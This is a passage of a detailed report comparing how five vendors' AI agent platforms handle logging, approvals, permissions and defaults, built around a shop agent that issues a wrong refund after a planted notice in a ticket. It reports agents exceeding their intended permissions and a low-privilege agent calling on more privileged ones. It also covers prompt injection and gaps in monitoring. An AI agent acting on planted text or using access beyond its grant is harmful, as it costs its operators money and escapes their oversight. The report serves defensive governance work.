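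In enforce mode, the gateway log showed denials. The wrong $480 refund would look like any other success in the log, but its trace should contain "ALLOW" and has a field for the rules that determined the decision. AWS may have made decisions easier to review since the preview, as it now advertises that every enforcement decision goes to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, through metrics and logs.

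AWS records changes to its settings in CloudTrail, a general log of requests to AWS services. If a developer switched the policy engine to log-only mode, the investigator should look for the change there.

### Google Cloud and Salesforce

Google Cloud's Admin Activity logs are always on and record changes to settings, such as edits to a governance policy. Its Data Access logs are off by default. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists the events in an agent's session under Data Access, along with code run in a sandbox (an isolated space for programs). So under the defaults, an investigator could learn who changed a policy but not what the agent did. Reading Data Access logs in the default storage also requires a more powerful role than reading Admin Activity logs, and an auditor without that role might wrongly conclude that the logs are empty.

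Gemini Enterprise, the product for employees, has its own usage logs. When somebody edits an agent, these logs list which fields changed but not the new values, according to Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging*. They also replace the text of prompts and responses with a placeholder unless an administrator has turned on a setting. This protects employees' privacy, but it would hide a planted notice. According to Google Cloud's *Manage observability settings*, some kinds of agent, including those that employees make in Workflow Builder, each have a separate setting, so turning it on for the main assistant doesn't turn it on for them.

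Salesforce's Setup Audit Trail records administrators' changes to settings by default, including who made each change and when. Agentforce's session records, which customers have to turn on, include the messages in each conversation and the steps the agent took. Before relying on the audit trail, a customer should edit a test agent's instructions and check whether the trail shows the old and new wording or only that someone made an edit.

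### How long the records last

These are the standard periods. Customers can lengthen many of them or export the records to their own storage.

| Record | On by default? | How long the vendor keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Purview audit log | Yes | 180 days, or up to 365 with an E5 license |
| Application Insights | No | 90 days |
| ServiceNow tool executions | Yes | 13 months |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | Yes | 90 days |
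| AWS gateway logs in CloudWatch | No | Until the customer deletes them |
| Google Admin Activity logs | Yes | 400 days |
| Google Data Access logs | No | 30 days |
| Salesforce Setup Audit Trail | Yes | 180 days |

An investigation that starts in March can still use most of these logs to examine a January refund, but Google's Data Access logs will be gone. If the customer's bank raises the refund in August, Purview's standard retention period and CloudTrail's will also have run out. The shop should choose a retention period at least as long as customers have to dispute a payment, and set up the export before it needs the logs.

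### Whose name is on the refund?

If the agent ran on its maker's account, the refund appears under the head of support's name. To find out that an agent issued it, the investigator has to match the payment to a tool call in the platform's log by time and order number. This is easy for one refund but tedious for 200. The shop's developers could make the match exact by having the refund tool write the conversation's ID into each payment record.

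The platforms differ in how clearly they identify an agent. Purview's conversation entries have separate fields for the user and the agent, and Gemini Enterprise logs an agent's own ID. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that an entry shows whether a request came from a user, a role or another AWS service. If several agents share a role, the role alone doesn't show which agent made the request. The gateway log entries in Kanno's test contained the company's AWS account number but no name for the agent or the person using it.

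It can be hard to tell who built an agent. Microsoft warns that the name displayed in Copilot Studio might not be the creator's. It tells makers to check the creation event in Purview or a column in the agent's database record instead. The database record is the better source for an old agent, because the Purview event may have expired.

Even a log that records every name identifies only the accounts involved. The agent decided to issue the $480 refund because of a notice a customer had written, and the payment went through the head of support's account. The investigator has to read the ticket to work that out.

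### Who reads the logs?

Someone who reads the log the next morning can search the other tickets for the same fake notice. If the finance department instead finds the refund by chance two months later, the attacker has had two months to repeat the attack.

Nobody at the shop will read 5,000 tool calls a week, so software has to pick out the few that deserve attention. Datadog, for example, has a rule that alerts a reviewer when somebody changes an agent's Application Insights settings. Datadog advises the reviewer to check whether that person owns the agent or had a reason to make the change. The rule depends on one of the two log entries that Datadog found unreliable, so the absence of an alert doesn't prove that nobody changed the settings.

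The shop can also compare its logs with the payment system every night. A refund with no matching tool call suggests that an agent or a person bypassed the gateway. This check can work even if nobody predicted the attack, but it wouldn't flag the $480 refund, which has a matching tool call. An employee might catch that one by reading the tickets behind 20 randomly chosen refunds a day, which takes an hour at three minutes each. If the shop issues 200 refunds a day, the sample has a one-in-ten chance of including any particular one. If an attacker repeats the trick 20 times, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of those refunds is sampled.

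The logs also need testing. A forum user replying to sachinajjaplar's post recommends performing each administrative action separately, writing down the event name that appears, and building alerts on those names instead of the documented ones. Datadog's four entries worked in October, but two had failed again by mid-November, so the shop would have to repeat the tests every few weeks.

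## How do the five platforms compare, and which controls are on by default?

Most platforms log changes to an agent's settings by default, so when the online shop investigates a wrong refund, it can probably find out who changed them. The controls that might have stopped the refund are usually optional.

The table below compares the five platforms as of early December 2026. "Maker" includes the developers who build agents on Google's and AWS's platforms. The approval entries for Salesforce and Google are based on 2025 documentation, so they are the most likely to be out of date.

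| Control | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Salesforce Agentforce | ServiceNow | Google | AWS AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector policy | Yes, but no policy exists until an administrator writes one | No direct equivalent; administrators decide who can build agents | No direct equivalent; administrators decide who can build agents | General cloud policies only, set by administrators | General cloud policies, set by administrators; makers can also list permitted tools |
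| Run-as identity | Usually the end user; makers can switch to their own account unless an administrator forbids it | The employee or the agent's own account, depending on the agent's type; administrators set permissions | Whoever started the agent; makers can change this | The account the maker assigns; administrators grant its roles | The role the maker assigns; administrators set its permissions |
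| Per-tool approval | Off; makers turn it on | Optional; makers turn it on | On for workflows, default unclear for an agent's tools; makers set it | Off; makers add it in code | None until an administrator writes a rule that requires it |
| Fixed rules on tool inputs | None until a maker adds a condition to a flow | None until a maker scripts one or an administrator adds a validation rule | None until an administrator adds a business rule | Administrators can restrict tools; a check on amounts is unconfirmed | None until an administrator attaches a policy engine, which then denies by default |
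| Run-time monitoring | Text check on; monitor for tool calls off; administrators connect it | Text checks only; default unclear | Off for MCP tools; administrators turn it on | Text checks only; default unclear | None until an administrator adds guardrail rules |
| Gate for event-triggered runs | Administrators may be able to block triggers; off | No separate gate; makers add conditions to the flow | Limits on repeated runs are on; the kill switch only warns; administrators set both | No separate gate; the maker's program answers confirmations | No separate gate by default; administrators can write stricter rules for unattended runs |
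| Audit log | Settings changes on; refund amounts need an extra service | Settings changes on; agent sessions off; administrators turn them on | Tool calls on; administrators choose which settings tables to audit | Settings changes on; agent sessions off; administrators turn them on | Settings changes on; tool calls off; administrators turn them on |

### Release status

Some of the newer controls aren't ready for an agent that pays real refunds.

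| Control | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| AWS: AgentCore Policy | Generally available since March 3, 2026 |
| AWS: Greenlight | Preview since December 1, 2026 |
| AWS: identities for individual agents in IAM | Preview, December 2026 |
| Google: identities for individual agents | Preview, late 2025 |
| Copilot Studio: request for information in a flow | Generally available since January 30, 2026 |
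| Copilot Studio: multistage approvals | Preview; general release was planned for March 2026 |
| Copilot Studio: approval switch for each tool | In development on September 1, 2026 |
| Copilot Studio: external monitor | Preview in February 2026; general release planned for June 2026 |
| Copilot Studio: block on maker credentials | General release planned for August 25, 2026 |
| Copilot Studio: advanced connector policies | Announced for June 4, 2026, then disabled |
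| Copilot Studio: hooks | Preview, September 2026 |

Sources conflict on two of these entries. The reference page for the request for information marks it as a preview, but Microsoft gives January 30 as its release date in a plan that shows full dates only for released features, so the reference page is probably out of date. For the external monitor, a copy of another Microsoft release plan lists June 2026, while an earlier notice reposted by itelio gave December 10, 2025. An administrator who finds the monitor in the admin center can check whether it still has a preview label.

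Defaults can also change without any action by the customer. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* described identities that an administrator had to turn on for each environment. By July 8, new agents received them automatically, according to Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*. An organization that never opened this setting may therefore have older agents without identities and newer agents with them.

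AWS's December previews include dollar limits, which KBY Technologies describes as part of a product called Bedrock Gateway. These limits cap what a company spends on language models, but are easy to mistake for refund limits. An agent could stay well within one while refunding $50,000.

### What the Microsoft licenses cover

Several of Microsoft's controls require an Agent 365 license. Simform, a software company, gives the list price as $15 per user per month. Since June 1, 2026, a new customer must also have a qualifying subscription, such as Microsoft 365 E5 or Business Premium. Agent 365 for 200 employees would cost the shop $36,000 a year on top of that subscription.

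Microsoft says that from July 1, 2026, organizations without the license lose discovery and configuration checks for Copilot Studio agents, threat detection and real-time protection for them, and the ability to search their activity in Defender. These include features that customers previously received through Defender for Cloud Apps, which suggests that keeping the older product isn't enough to retain them, although Microsoft elsewhere described its real-time protection as "unchanged". The setup page for the agent inventory still accepts the older combination of licenses, probably because Microsoft wrote it before the change.

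Losing the monitor could also leave a gap in the logs. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, reports that Defender's real-time protection adds logging of agents' outbound tool calls in Purview. An organization that lets the license lapse may want to check whether these entries continue.

Some identity controls cost nothing extra. Simform reports that any employee can view the list of agent identities, and that an administrator with the right role can disable one. Conditional Access for agents, which sets conditions on their sign-ins, requires a paid Entra license and Agent 365 for every user. A refund tool may run on its maker's account rather than the agent's identity, so the shop should test whether disabling the identity stops refunds before relying on it as an emergency stop.

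### Controls that ship switched off

Microsoft calls custom agents in Copilot Studio "secure by default" because they have built-in protection against prompt injection. That protection is on from the start, but prompt injection is only one reason an agent might issue a wrong refund.

Suppose a maker adds a refund workflow to an agent and accepts every default. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the agent may use the tool at any time, the model fills in the inputs, and the setting "Ask the end user before running" is "No". The model can therefore decide when to issue a refund and how large it is. Microsoft recommends asking the user before running a tool that makes changes on the user's behalf, but the maker has to turn that setting on. If the shop has no data policy and no external monitor, the remaining protections are the account's permissions, any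 condition inside the workflow and the built-in text check.

AgentCore Policy, which AWS describes as "default deny", denies actions by default only on gateways that have a policy engine. A developer can therefore build a working refund agent without encountering the default deny. Similarly, Greenlight's default deny covers only the agents that a team has put under Greenlight's control.

Vendors have a practical reason to leave such controls off. When an administrator forbids maker credentials in Copilot Studio, every existing agent in the environment switches to end-user credentials almost at once, and scheduled agents fail. If Microsoft suddenly made that the default, agents might stop working for thousands of customers.

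A vendor can avoid this by changing the default only for new customers or new agents. ServiceNow, for example, denied access to agents without an access list on new instances but left the permissive rule on older ones. This avoids disrupting existing agents, but leaves the oldest ones, which may have had the least review, with the weakest defaults. An administrator who has used a platform for years therefore shouldn't rely on a description of its current defaults.

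A few useful controls are on by default. ServiceNow normally runs an agent with the permissions of the person who started it and limits repeated runs. Both settings work even if nobody at the shop knows about them, but neither would stop a single wrong refund if the employee who started the agent has a high refund limit.

### Approval that only the maker can add

At AWS's conference in December, Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at the company, said, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (Albertson, *Agents at the center*, 2026). On most of these platforms, the agent's maker also decides whether a person has to approve its actions.

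In Copilot Studio, the maker controls both the existing question to the user and the planned approval switch. Microsoft says multistage approvals exist "exclusively in agent flows", so they don't cover a refund tool that the maker connects directly. Administrators have no approval setting that would require a supervisor to approve every large refund across all agents.

ServiceNow's central setting can remove supervision but not add it, so administrators cannot use it to require supervision for a refund tool that its maker set to run without it. Salesforce and Google also leave confirmation to the people who build the agent.

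AWS gives administrators more control. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes gateway rules that require human approval for high-value actions, and rules that tighten an agent's permissions when no person is engaged. The agent's developer can't remove these rules by changing the agent's code. Since the policy engine only allows or denies calls, the company would presumably still have to build the step for getting a supervisor's decision and recording it.

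Creatio, a software vendor outside these five, offers a simpler version. Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* explains that a policy can apply to one agent or to every agent in a workspace. When an agent calls a covered tool, the platform pauses it and sends a request to a reviewer. If the reviewer refuses or doesn't answer in time, the agent continues without running the tool. An administrator could set a workspace-wide policy for the refund tool, and a maker who later built a second refund agent wouldn't have to remember to add the approval step.

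A central approval policy can also do harm if it covers too much. An administrator who required approval for every tool would send supervisors thousands of order lookups a week and risk approval fatigue. Makers often know better than administrators which tool calls matter. The best arrangement would let an administrator set a minimum, such as approval for every refund above $500, and let makers add approvals but not remove that one.

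On a platform without such a setting, account caps in the payment system can enforce the minimum. If only the approval flow's account can refund more than $500, an agent whose maker omits the flow can't issue refunds above that amount. This works for refunds because they have an amount. Emails are harder to restrict this way because a mail account's permissions usually apply equally to a delivery update and a promise to replace a television.

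### Limits that stop at the gateway

In its announcement of temporal policies and rate limiting, AWS argues that limits belong in shared infrastructure because separate teams would each write them differently. It calls the gateway the natural place for them "because every call passes through it". The argument is sound for calls that pass through the gateway, but a company may have agents on several platforms, and some of their calls may not pass through it.

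Suppose the shop builds its website agent on AWS, its mailbox agent in Copilot Studio and its finance agent on Google's platform. Each vendor's gateway checks only the calls sent through it. If the finance department lowers the refund limit from $500 to $400, somebody has to change it in up to three places. If they forget one, the agent there keeps the $500 limit, and the shop probably won't notice until that agent issues a $480 refund.

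Microsoft is building a central list of agents that could at least help the shop find all three. On November 17, 2026, it announced that agents on Agentforce, AgentCore, Google Vertex AI and ServiceNow would receive Entra identities when a customer connects those platforms to Agent 365. The features were in preview and varied by platform, with the rollout due to finish in December. Administrators could see who owns each agent and which tools it uses, and could revoke its access. Microsoft gave no indication in the announcement that Agent 365 would check the amount of a refund that an AWS agent sends to the payment system.

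Salesforce's validation rules and ServiceNow's business rules are attached to records, so they can catch writes to those records by agents on other vendors' platforms. This is particularly useful for Salesforce customers who open their data to outside agents through AIforce. But these rules can't stop a refund that is never recorded in Salesforce or ServiceNow.

The payment system is a better place than any of the gateways to set a single number like the refund limit, because all the agents have to use the payment system. The gateways are more useful for limits that the payment system can't apply, such as a rule that only the website agent may issue refunds in response to a chat.

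### What the AI Agent Index found about ServiceNow

The table shows which controls exist, not how well they work. The AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects what developers disclose about their agents' design and safety. Every entry has the same fields, with links to public documents and archived copies. The researchers enter "None found" where they located nothing.

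The AI Agent Index's entry on ServiceNow, *AI Agents*, lists "None found" for risks evaluated, internal safety evaluation results, and outside testing or audits. It describes the background guardrails as "unclear". The compliance standards it lists apply to ServiceNow generally, not specifically to its agents. It does list a vulnerability-reporting program and research by the security company AppOmni on prompt-injection risks when ServiceNow's agents can discover one another.

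Despite the "None found" result, ServiceNow may have tested its agents privately or shared results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. ServiceNow's entry still uses the older Now Assist name, so it may miss documents published since the name changed to Otto. Under "Emergency stop", it omits the kill switch and the limits on repeated runs, and instead repeats a sentence about the agent showing its reasoning, which isn't a way to stop the agent.

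Even so, the missing results matter to a customer. An administrator can look up in ServiceNow's documentation how many times an agent may run in 15 minutes, but the index found no comparable public figure for how often the agent chooses the wrong action or how often planted text succeeds against it. Without those figures, the shop can't calculate how many wrong refunds the limits will let through, so it has to run its own tests.

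### More settings, more mistakes

AWS offers the most precise rules on tool inputs, and its temporal policies can also cap the total refunded in a session. With a $500 session cap, the policy engine could refuse the second of two $400 refunds, which the ordinary $500 limit per refund would allow.

These rules are also harder to get right. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS's tools for formally analyzing Cedar rules don't support temporal conditions, so a rule set that includes them can't be analyzed in the same way. If the shop added a session cap to its existing refund rules, it could lose the automatic search for contradictions. The rules can also take longer to evaluate as the record of earlier events grows. Greenlight is meant to check rules that depend on earlier events, but it is still in preview.

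InfoQ also warns that a rule can work when an agent makes calls one after another but fail when it sends several at once. For example, if an agent requests two $400 refunds at the same moment, both might pass the check because neither has been paid yet. A developer who tests the cap with one refund and then another wouldn't see the problem. The shop should send both requests together and measure how much money leaves the payment system.

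Salesforce makes it harder for makers to choose the wrong credentials, a common mistake, because the agent's type determines whose account it uses. In Copilot Studio, makers choose between end-user and maker credentials. Salesforce's approach is less flexible, since a company that wants a service agent to act with each customer's own permissions has to build identity checks into the agent's actions.

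Fewer settings can also leave a company without a control it needs. Copilot Studio's data policies have no setting for a refund limit, so administrators can't enter the wrong amount, but the shop has to set its limit elsewhere. If the payment system has no per-account cap and nobody at the shop can build a restricted connector, the shop may not be able to let its agents handle refunds at all.

The table shows no overall winner. Microsoft has the most developed controls over what makers may connect, which suits a company where hundreds of employees build agents. AWS is stronger on rules for individual calls, but a company using it needs developers to route every call through the gateway and test the rules. ServiceNow has useful limits on repeated runs by default, and Salesforce's validation rules suit companies that already keep their refund records in Salesforce. Google's controls over which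 agent may use which tool would keep the help-desk agent away from refunds, but the shop would need to test whether a dollar limit works.

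## How do organizations configure these controls in practice?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many agents on the five platforms run under a data policy, wait for a supervisor's approval or have a refund limit. The vendors are in the best position to count them; Microsoft Defender, for example, can store snapshots of an agent's sign-in settings and tools. But vendors mostly publish how many agents customers run and how busy those agents are. Microsoft (2026) measured which agents built in Copilot Studio and its simpler Agent Builder were in use during the last 28 days of November 2025, and broke the results down by industry, not by setting.

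The other evidence comes from security researchers, scans of real accounts, interviews and surveys. Security vendors paid for many of the scans and surveys and sell remedies for the problems they report, so it matters exactly what each scan or survey measured.

### Ten mistakes in Copilot Studio

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers listed ten common misconfigurations that they had seen in real Copilot Studio environments. They fall into six groups by cause:

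| Cause | Misconfigurations | How they come about |
|---|---|---|
| Oversharing | Agents open to the whole organization or to broad groups | Sharing widely is quick, and often nothing limits it |
| Missing authentication | Agents that people can use without signing in | The maker turned sign-in off for a test or thought it was optional |
| Misused credentials | Tools that run on the maker's account; passwords or API keys written into the agent | The maker took a shortcut during development |
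| Uncontrolled email or HTTP | Emails to outside addresses or to recipients the model picks; risky direct web requests | The maker copied a sample request or didn't restrict the recipients |
| Abandonment | Unused agents and connections; agents whose owner has left; MCP tools that nobody reviews | The project ended, but nobody removed the agent or tool |
| Missing instructions | Agents that choose their own tools without written guidance | The maker left the instructions blank or incomplete |

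One agent can have several of these problems. In Microsoft's example, someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent with simple instructions and uses an MCP tool to connect it to a company database. They then decide the agent doesn't need authentication because it is "only" for internal use. The security team gets no alert, and nobody reviews the agent before it goes live.

Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten problems, but its post doesn't list which. Missing authentication and the MCP tool are two. Broad sharing is probably a third. Maker credentials are probably a fourth, because an agent that doesn't ask users to sign in can't easily use their accounts. The others must come from details that Microsoft left out.

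Microsoft writes that readers might be surprised how often agents have the problems on its list, but gives no frequencies. An administrator can't tell whether maker credentials are a problem in 1% of agents or 40%, or whether they are more common than abandoned agents. The list is still useful as a checklist, and Microsoft supplies search queries for each problem, so an organization with the right Defender setup can count its own cases.

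Those counts need some interpretation. One query finds every agent with an MCP tool, including agents that use the tool safely. Another finds published agents that nobody has used for 30 days, which would include one that the finance department needs only for the annual accounts.

The list of ten problems mainly covers who can access an agent and which resources it can use. It has no entry for a missing refund limit or approval step, so an agent with none of the ten problems could still pay a wrong $5,000 refund. Microsoft does, however, recommend human approval when it discusses risky emails.

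### ServiceNow agents that could find each other

Accepting the defaults can also leave a customer with a risky configuration. In November 2025, AppOmni reported that ServiceNow grouped agents into teams and made them discoverable to each other by default, which let a low-privilege agent use more privileged ones. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this behavior and updated its documentation.

Administrators can reduce the risk by putting agents with different jobs in separate teams, so that an agent that only summarizes tickets can't call on one that issues refunds. AppOmni also recommends using supervised mode for tools that change records or send email, and keeping the system property that overrides supervision turned off. It advises customers to monitor what their agents do, and sells a product for this.

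### Permissions in scans of real accounts

Scans record actual settings, so they don't depend on IT managers' accounts of them. In *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (February 2026), the security vendor Tenable reported on cloud accounts it had analyzed, without giving the number of organizations. In 18% of the organizations, it found roles with excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could use, including 13% where it rated the exposure as critical. The other 82% aren't necessarily more careful, since some may not use those services.

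Tenable also found that 70% of the roles for Amazon Bedrock agents were inactive. An inactive role keeps its permissions, so anyone who breaks into the account could use them. This fits Microsoft's observation about abandoned agents.

Opsin (2026), which sells software for governing agents, analyzed companies' production environments in eight industries between March 2025 and June 2026, but doesn't say how many companies it studied. According to its headline, 60% of enterprise agents have too many permissions, but one of the figures behind this covers only agents that had received more than the default access. Of those, 60% got access to everything. If makers had expanded the access of only one agent in ten, the agents with access to everything would be 6% of all agents.

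Opsin also reported a broader figure, judging that 60% of agents could do more than their original stated purpose required. The result depends on how Opsin compares an agent's purpose with its tools. A shop's agent whose stated purpose is to answer questions about orders would presumably count if it could also issue refunds, even if the payment system capped those refunds at $20.

Agents that run on an employee's account also inherit permissions the employee doesn't use. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, by the security vendors Oso and Cyera, covered the permissions of 2.4 million workers and found that even active users exercised only 17% of their permissions over 90 days. Some unused permissions are necessary. For example, a supervisor may need to approve a $5,000 refund only twice a year, but an agent on the supervisor's account could use that permission every night.

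None of these scans gives the share of agents that can change records, which would be more useful for judging high-stakes actions. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) suggests that agents are doing more of this work. It covers businesses that had Agentforce agents in production every month from February 2025 to April 2026. The average agent could use two skills at the beginning of 2025 and six by the end of the year. The number of actions relative to the amount of text grew by 15% a month, which would be more than a fivefold increase in a year. But many of those actions may only look up a record, and the sample leaves out companies that switched their agents off for a month, perhaps because something had gone wrong.

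### How often a person has to approve

Surveys suggest that most organizations keep a person involved somewhere. PPC Land describes a survey by Nylas, a communications infrastructure company. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) presents a survey by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, with funding from the security vendor Aembit, which also helped write the questions. The consulting firm KPMG and the research firm Gartner (2025) also ran surveys.

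| Survey | Sample and date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nylas, in PPC Land | 1,026 developers, product managers and technology leaders; December 2025 | How much approval agents need | Every action, 38.1%; some actions, 52.6%; none, 4% |
| Baron (security vendor paid) | 228 IT and security professionals; January 2026 | Controls on high-impact or sensitive actions | Policy limits, 59%; human approval, 53%; logging and later monitoring only, 39%; run-time checks, 32% |
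| KPMG | 130 respondents; fourth quarter of 2025 | Safeguards for agents | 60% restrict access to sensitive data without human oversight; nearly half use human checks in high-risk workflows |
| Gartner | 360 IT application leaders; May and June 2025 | Whether they were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | 15% were |

About nine in ten teams in the Nylas survey require approval for at least some agent actions. That looks more reassuring than the other surveys' results, but the actions that need approval may not be the high-stakes ones, since 49.1% of respondents said they would trust an agent to email customers without approval, and 29.9% would let one change system settings. Respondents may also have used words loosely, because 58.7% described their current agents as systems that carry out complex workflows without human intervention, which is hard to reconcile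 with the 4% whose agents need no approval.

Baron's question is more relevant to the shop because it specifically covers high-impact actions. Only about half of the respondents reported human approval for them. The 39% who chose logging and monitoring "only" are more worrying. If they took that word literally, their organizations had nothing to stop a high-impact action before it happened. However, respondents could select several answers, so some of the 39% may also have had an approval step.

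"Human in the loop" can also mean that a person validates an agent's outputs but doesn't oversee each action. KPMG (2026) found that 52% of respondents favored this version in the second quarter of 2026. It works for a draft email, because nothing has happened yet when the person reads it. With a refund, the shop may have already paid by the time the person sees the output. In KPMG's survey for the previous quarter, 43% had set a stricter limit by naming high-risk uses where they wouldn't let agents act autonomously, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

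### Short runs and read-only agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied individual agents rather than whole organizations. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners online, then kept the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Technology companies, including Amazon, Google and IBM, supported the research with gifts.

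Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. These agents weren't working alone for hours, but that doesn't mean a person approved their actions. The shop's agent, for example, looks up an order, pays the refund and emails the customer in three steps. By this measure, it would count among the most closely supervised agents in the study even if nobody ever approved a refund.

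The interviews provide better evidence of how teams actually restrict agents. One team's agent investigates technical faults and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the systems it investigates. Other teams let an agent make changes only in a sandbox, where fixed checks run before any change reaches the live system. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it. Agents that serve outside customers tend to have the tightest limits, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

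These teams said that they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and that security mostly followed from designs such as read-only access. Read-only access protects against wrong refunds but not against leaks, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data.

The study probably offers little evidence about agents that employees such as HR specialists build quickly in Copilot Studio. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 had written their own agent software, and many participants came from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents can also do much longer jobs now than in 2025, so the share that stops within ten steps may have fallen.

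### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined agents' actions directly, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made with the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

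Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call from its context. It couldn't detect a refund cap in a customer's payment system or a later review, so the true share with safeguards could be higher. Claude could also have mistaken a written instruction for a working control. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and customer service made up no more than a few percent.

These averages don't show whether the irreversible calls were among those with safeguards, which matters most for the shop. In a separate comparison, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the calls in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

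People also loosen approval settings as they get used to an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, but by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. Relying on interruptions instead of approvals can work for programming, where a person can usually undo a bad edit, but a supervisor who interrupts the shop's agent just after it has paid $800 is too late to stop the payment.

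### One careful company, 30 careless agents

The scans and surveys can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. The shop might have one refund agent with a carefully tested approval step, along with 30 small agents that employees built for themselves. The head of IT could truthfully say in a survey that the shop requires human approval for high-risk actions. A scan might show that the 30 small agents have no approval step and that several of them have access to customer records.

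The two results measure different things. Most surveys count organizations, scans often count agents or roles, and Anthropic counted tool calls. One busy, well-controlled agent can make most of a company's tool calls while its badly configured agents are rarely used. Such a company would look safe in a count of calls even though a count of agents would make it look unsafe. For high-stakes actions, the best measure would be the share of refunds, access grants and similar calls that passed through a working gate, but none of these sources reports it.

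### Agents without owners or clear records

Many companies have agents without a defined owner. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports on a survey of 445 IT and security professionals conducted in September and November 2025. The security vendor Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Another 34% put the share between 26% and 50%.

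In the survey, 53% of respondents said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said that this never happened. Most of the others presumably didn't know. Zenity's chief executive counted everyone outside the 8% and called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which the answers don't support.

The evidence on logging is similar. Baron reports that 68% of organizations "cannot clearly distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's. The detailed results show that these respondents couldn't do so *very* clearly, so some could probably manage it with effort. Separately, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it, but only 25% agreed strongly. Shared accounts help explain the difficulty. Respondents could choose several answers when asked how they represent an agent's identity, and 43% named shared or generic accounts,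 while 31% named a human user's identity.

Organizations have adopted written policies faster than record-keeping. According to *Agentic AI is here* (2026), a survey report by the document storage company Box, the share of organizations with established or advanced governance frameworks rose from 24% in 2025 to 73% in 2026, but only 39% reported comprehensive visibility. A framework can require a shop to review every refund above $500, but the review won't happen unless someone also builds it into the refund flow.

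### Why available controls go unused

People who build agents often don't know about the controls. Opsin found that employees without an engineering background, such as those in customer support and operations, built 67% of the agents it analyzed. A maker on the shop's support team may know when a customer deserves a refund but not that the agent pays it from the head of support's account. Review often doesn't make up for this. AlgeriaTech cites a 2026 survey by the security vendor Gravitee in which only 14.4% of respondents had full security or IT approval for all their agents before launch.

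**Test settings also end up in daily use.** A maker turns off sign-in to try an agent quickly, pastes in an API key while looking for a fault, or uses maker credentials because they work at once. The agent passes its test, and the maker publishes it with those settings. Users don't notice a problem, since an agent with too much access answers questions just as well. Copilot Studio warns about some of these settings, but the maker can ignore the warning. Microsoft recommends that administrators allow risky tools such as HTTP requests in development environments and block them in production, so that the maker has to replace the shortcut before release.

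Safer settings take time to set up, and speed is a major reason companies want agents. In the Nylas survey, 69.3% of respondents gave faster responses as a reason for adopting agents, while security approvals were the most common obstacle, at 49.8%. Among Baron's respondents, 27% estimated that setting up and maintaining sign-ins and credentials for a typical agent takes at least four days of engineering work, 40% estimated three days or less, and most of the rest weren't sure. At four days each, 20 agents would take 80 working days. This makes it tempting to use a shared account that already works, even if it has far more permissions than any of the agents needs.

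Licensing may also affect which controls organizations use, since several of Microsoft's require Agent 365. But none of the surveys above reports how many organizations go without a control because of its price.

A control can go unused when it is unclear who owns it, even if everyone agrees that it is a good idea. In Baron's survey, 28% said the security team was mainly responsible for how agents sign in and get access, 21% named developers, and 19% named the IT department, while 9% said nobody clearly was. At the shop, the support team could assume IT had set a refund cap, while IT assumed the support team had chosen the right one. KPMG attributes part of this problem to governance that companies designed for either people or narrow automation, whereas an agent makes its own decisions within limits that people set.

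Most companies also have to manage these controls on more than one platform. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 5% of organizations used a single agent platform, while 44% used two or three and 43% used four or more. Digital IT News' *2026 State of AI Development Report by OutSystems* (2026) reports that 12% of nearly 1,900 IT leaders surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026 had a central platform for controlling their agents. OutSystems, the software company that ran the survey, sells software for this purpose. Without a central platform, an administrator who learns to block maker credentials in Copilot Studio still has to find out whether AWS and ServiceNow have the same problem under another name.

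Some administrators choose the wrong control. In a support article, Microsoft describes organizations where makers could publish agents without authentication "despite attempts to enforce authentication settings". It suggests several measures, including role-based access and a review of existing policies. The most specific is the data policy block on unauthenticated chat, which is easy to miss in a list of connectors.

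### When restrictions go too far

Gartner (2026) warns that applying the same controls to every agent restricts simple agents too much and autonomous ones too little. It recommends matching the controls to an agent's level of autonomy, starting with agents that can only read from defined sources. A shop, for example, could take an afternoon to approve an agent that answers parking questions and spend the rest of its review time on one that issues refunds.

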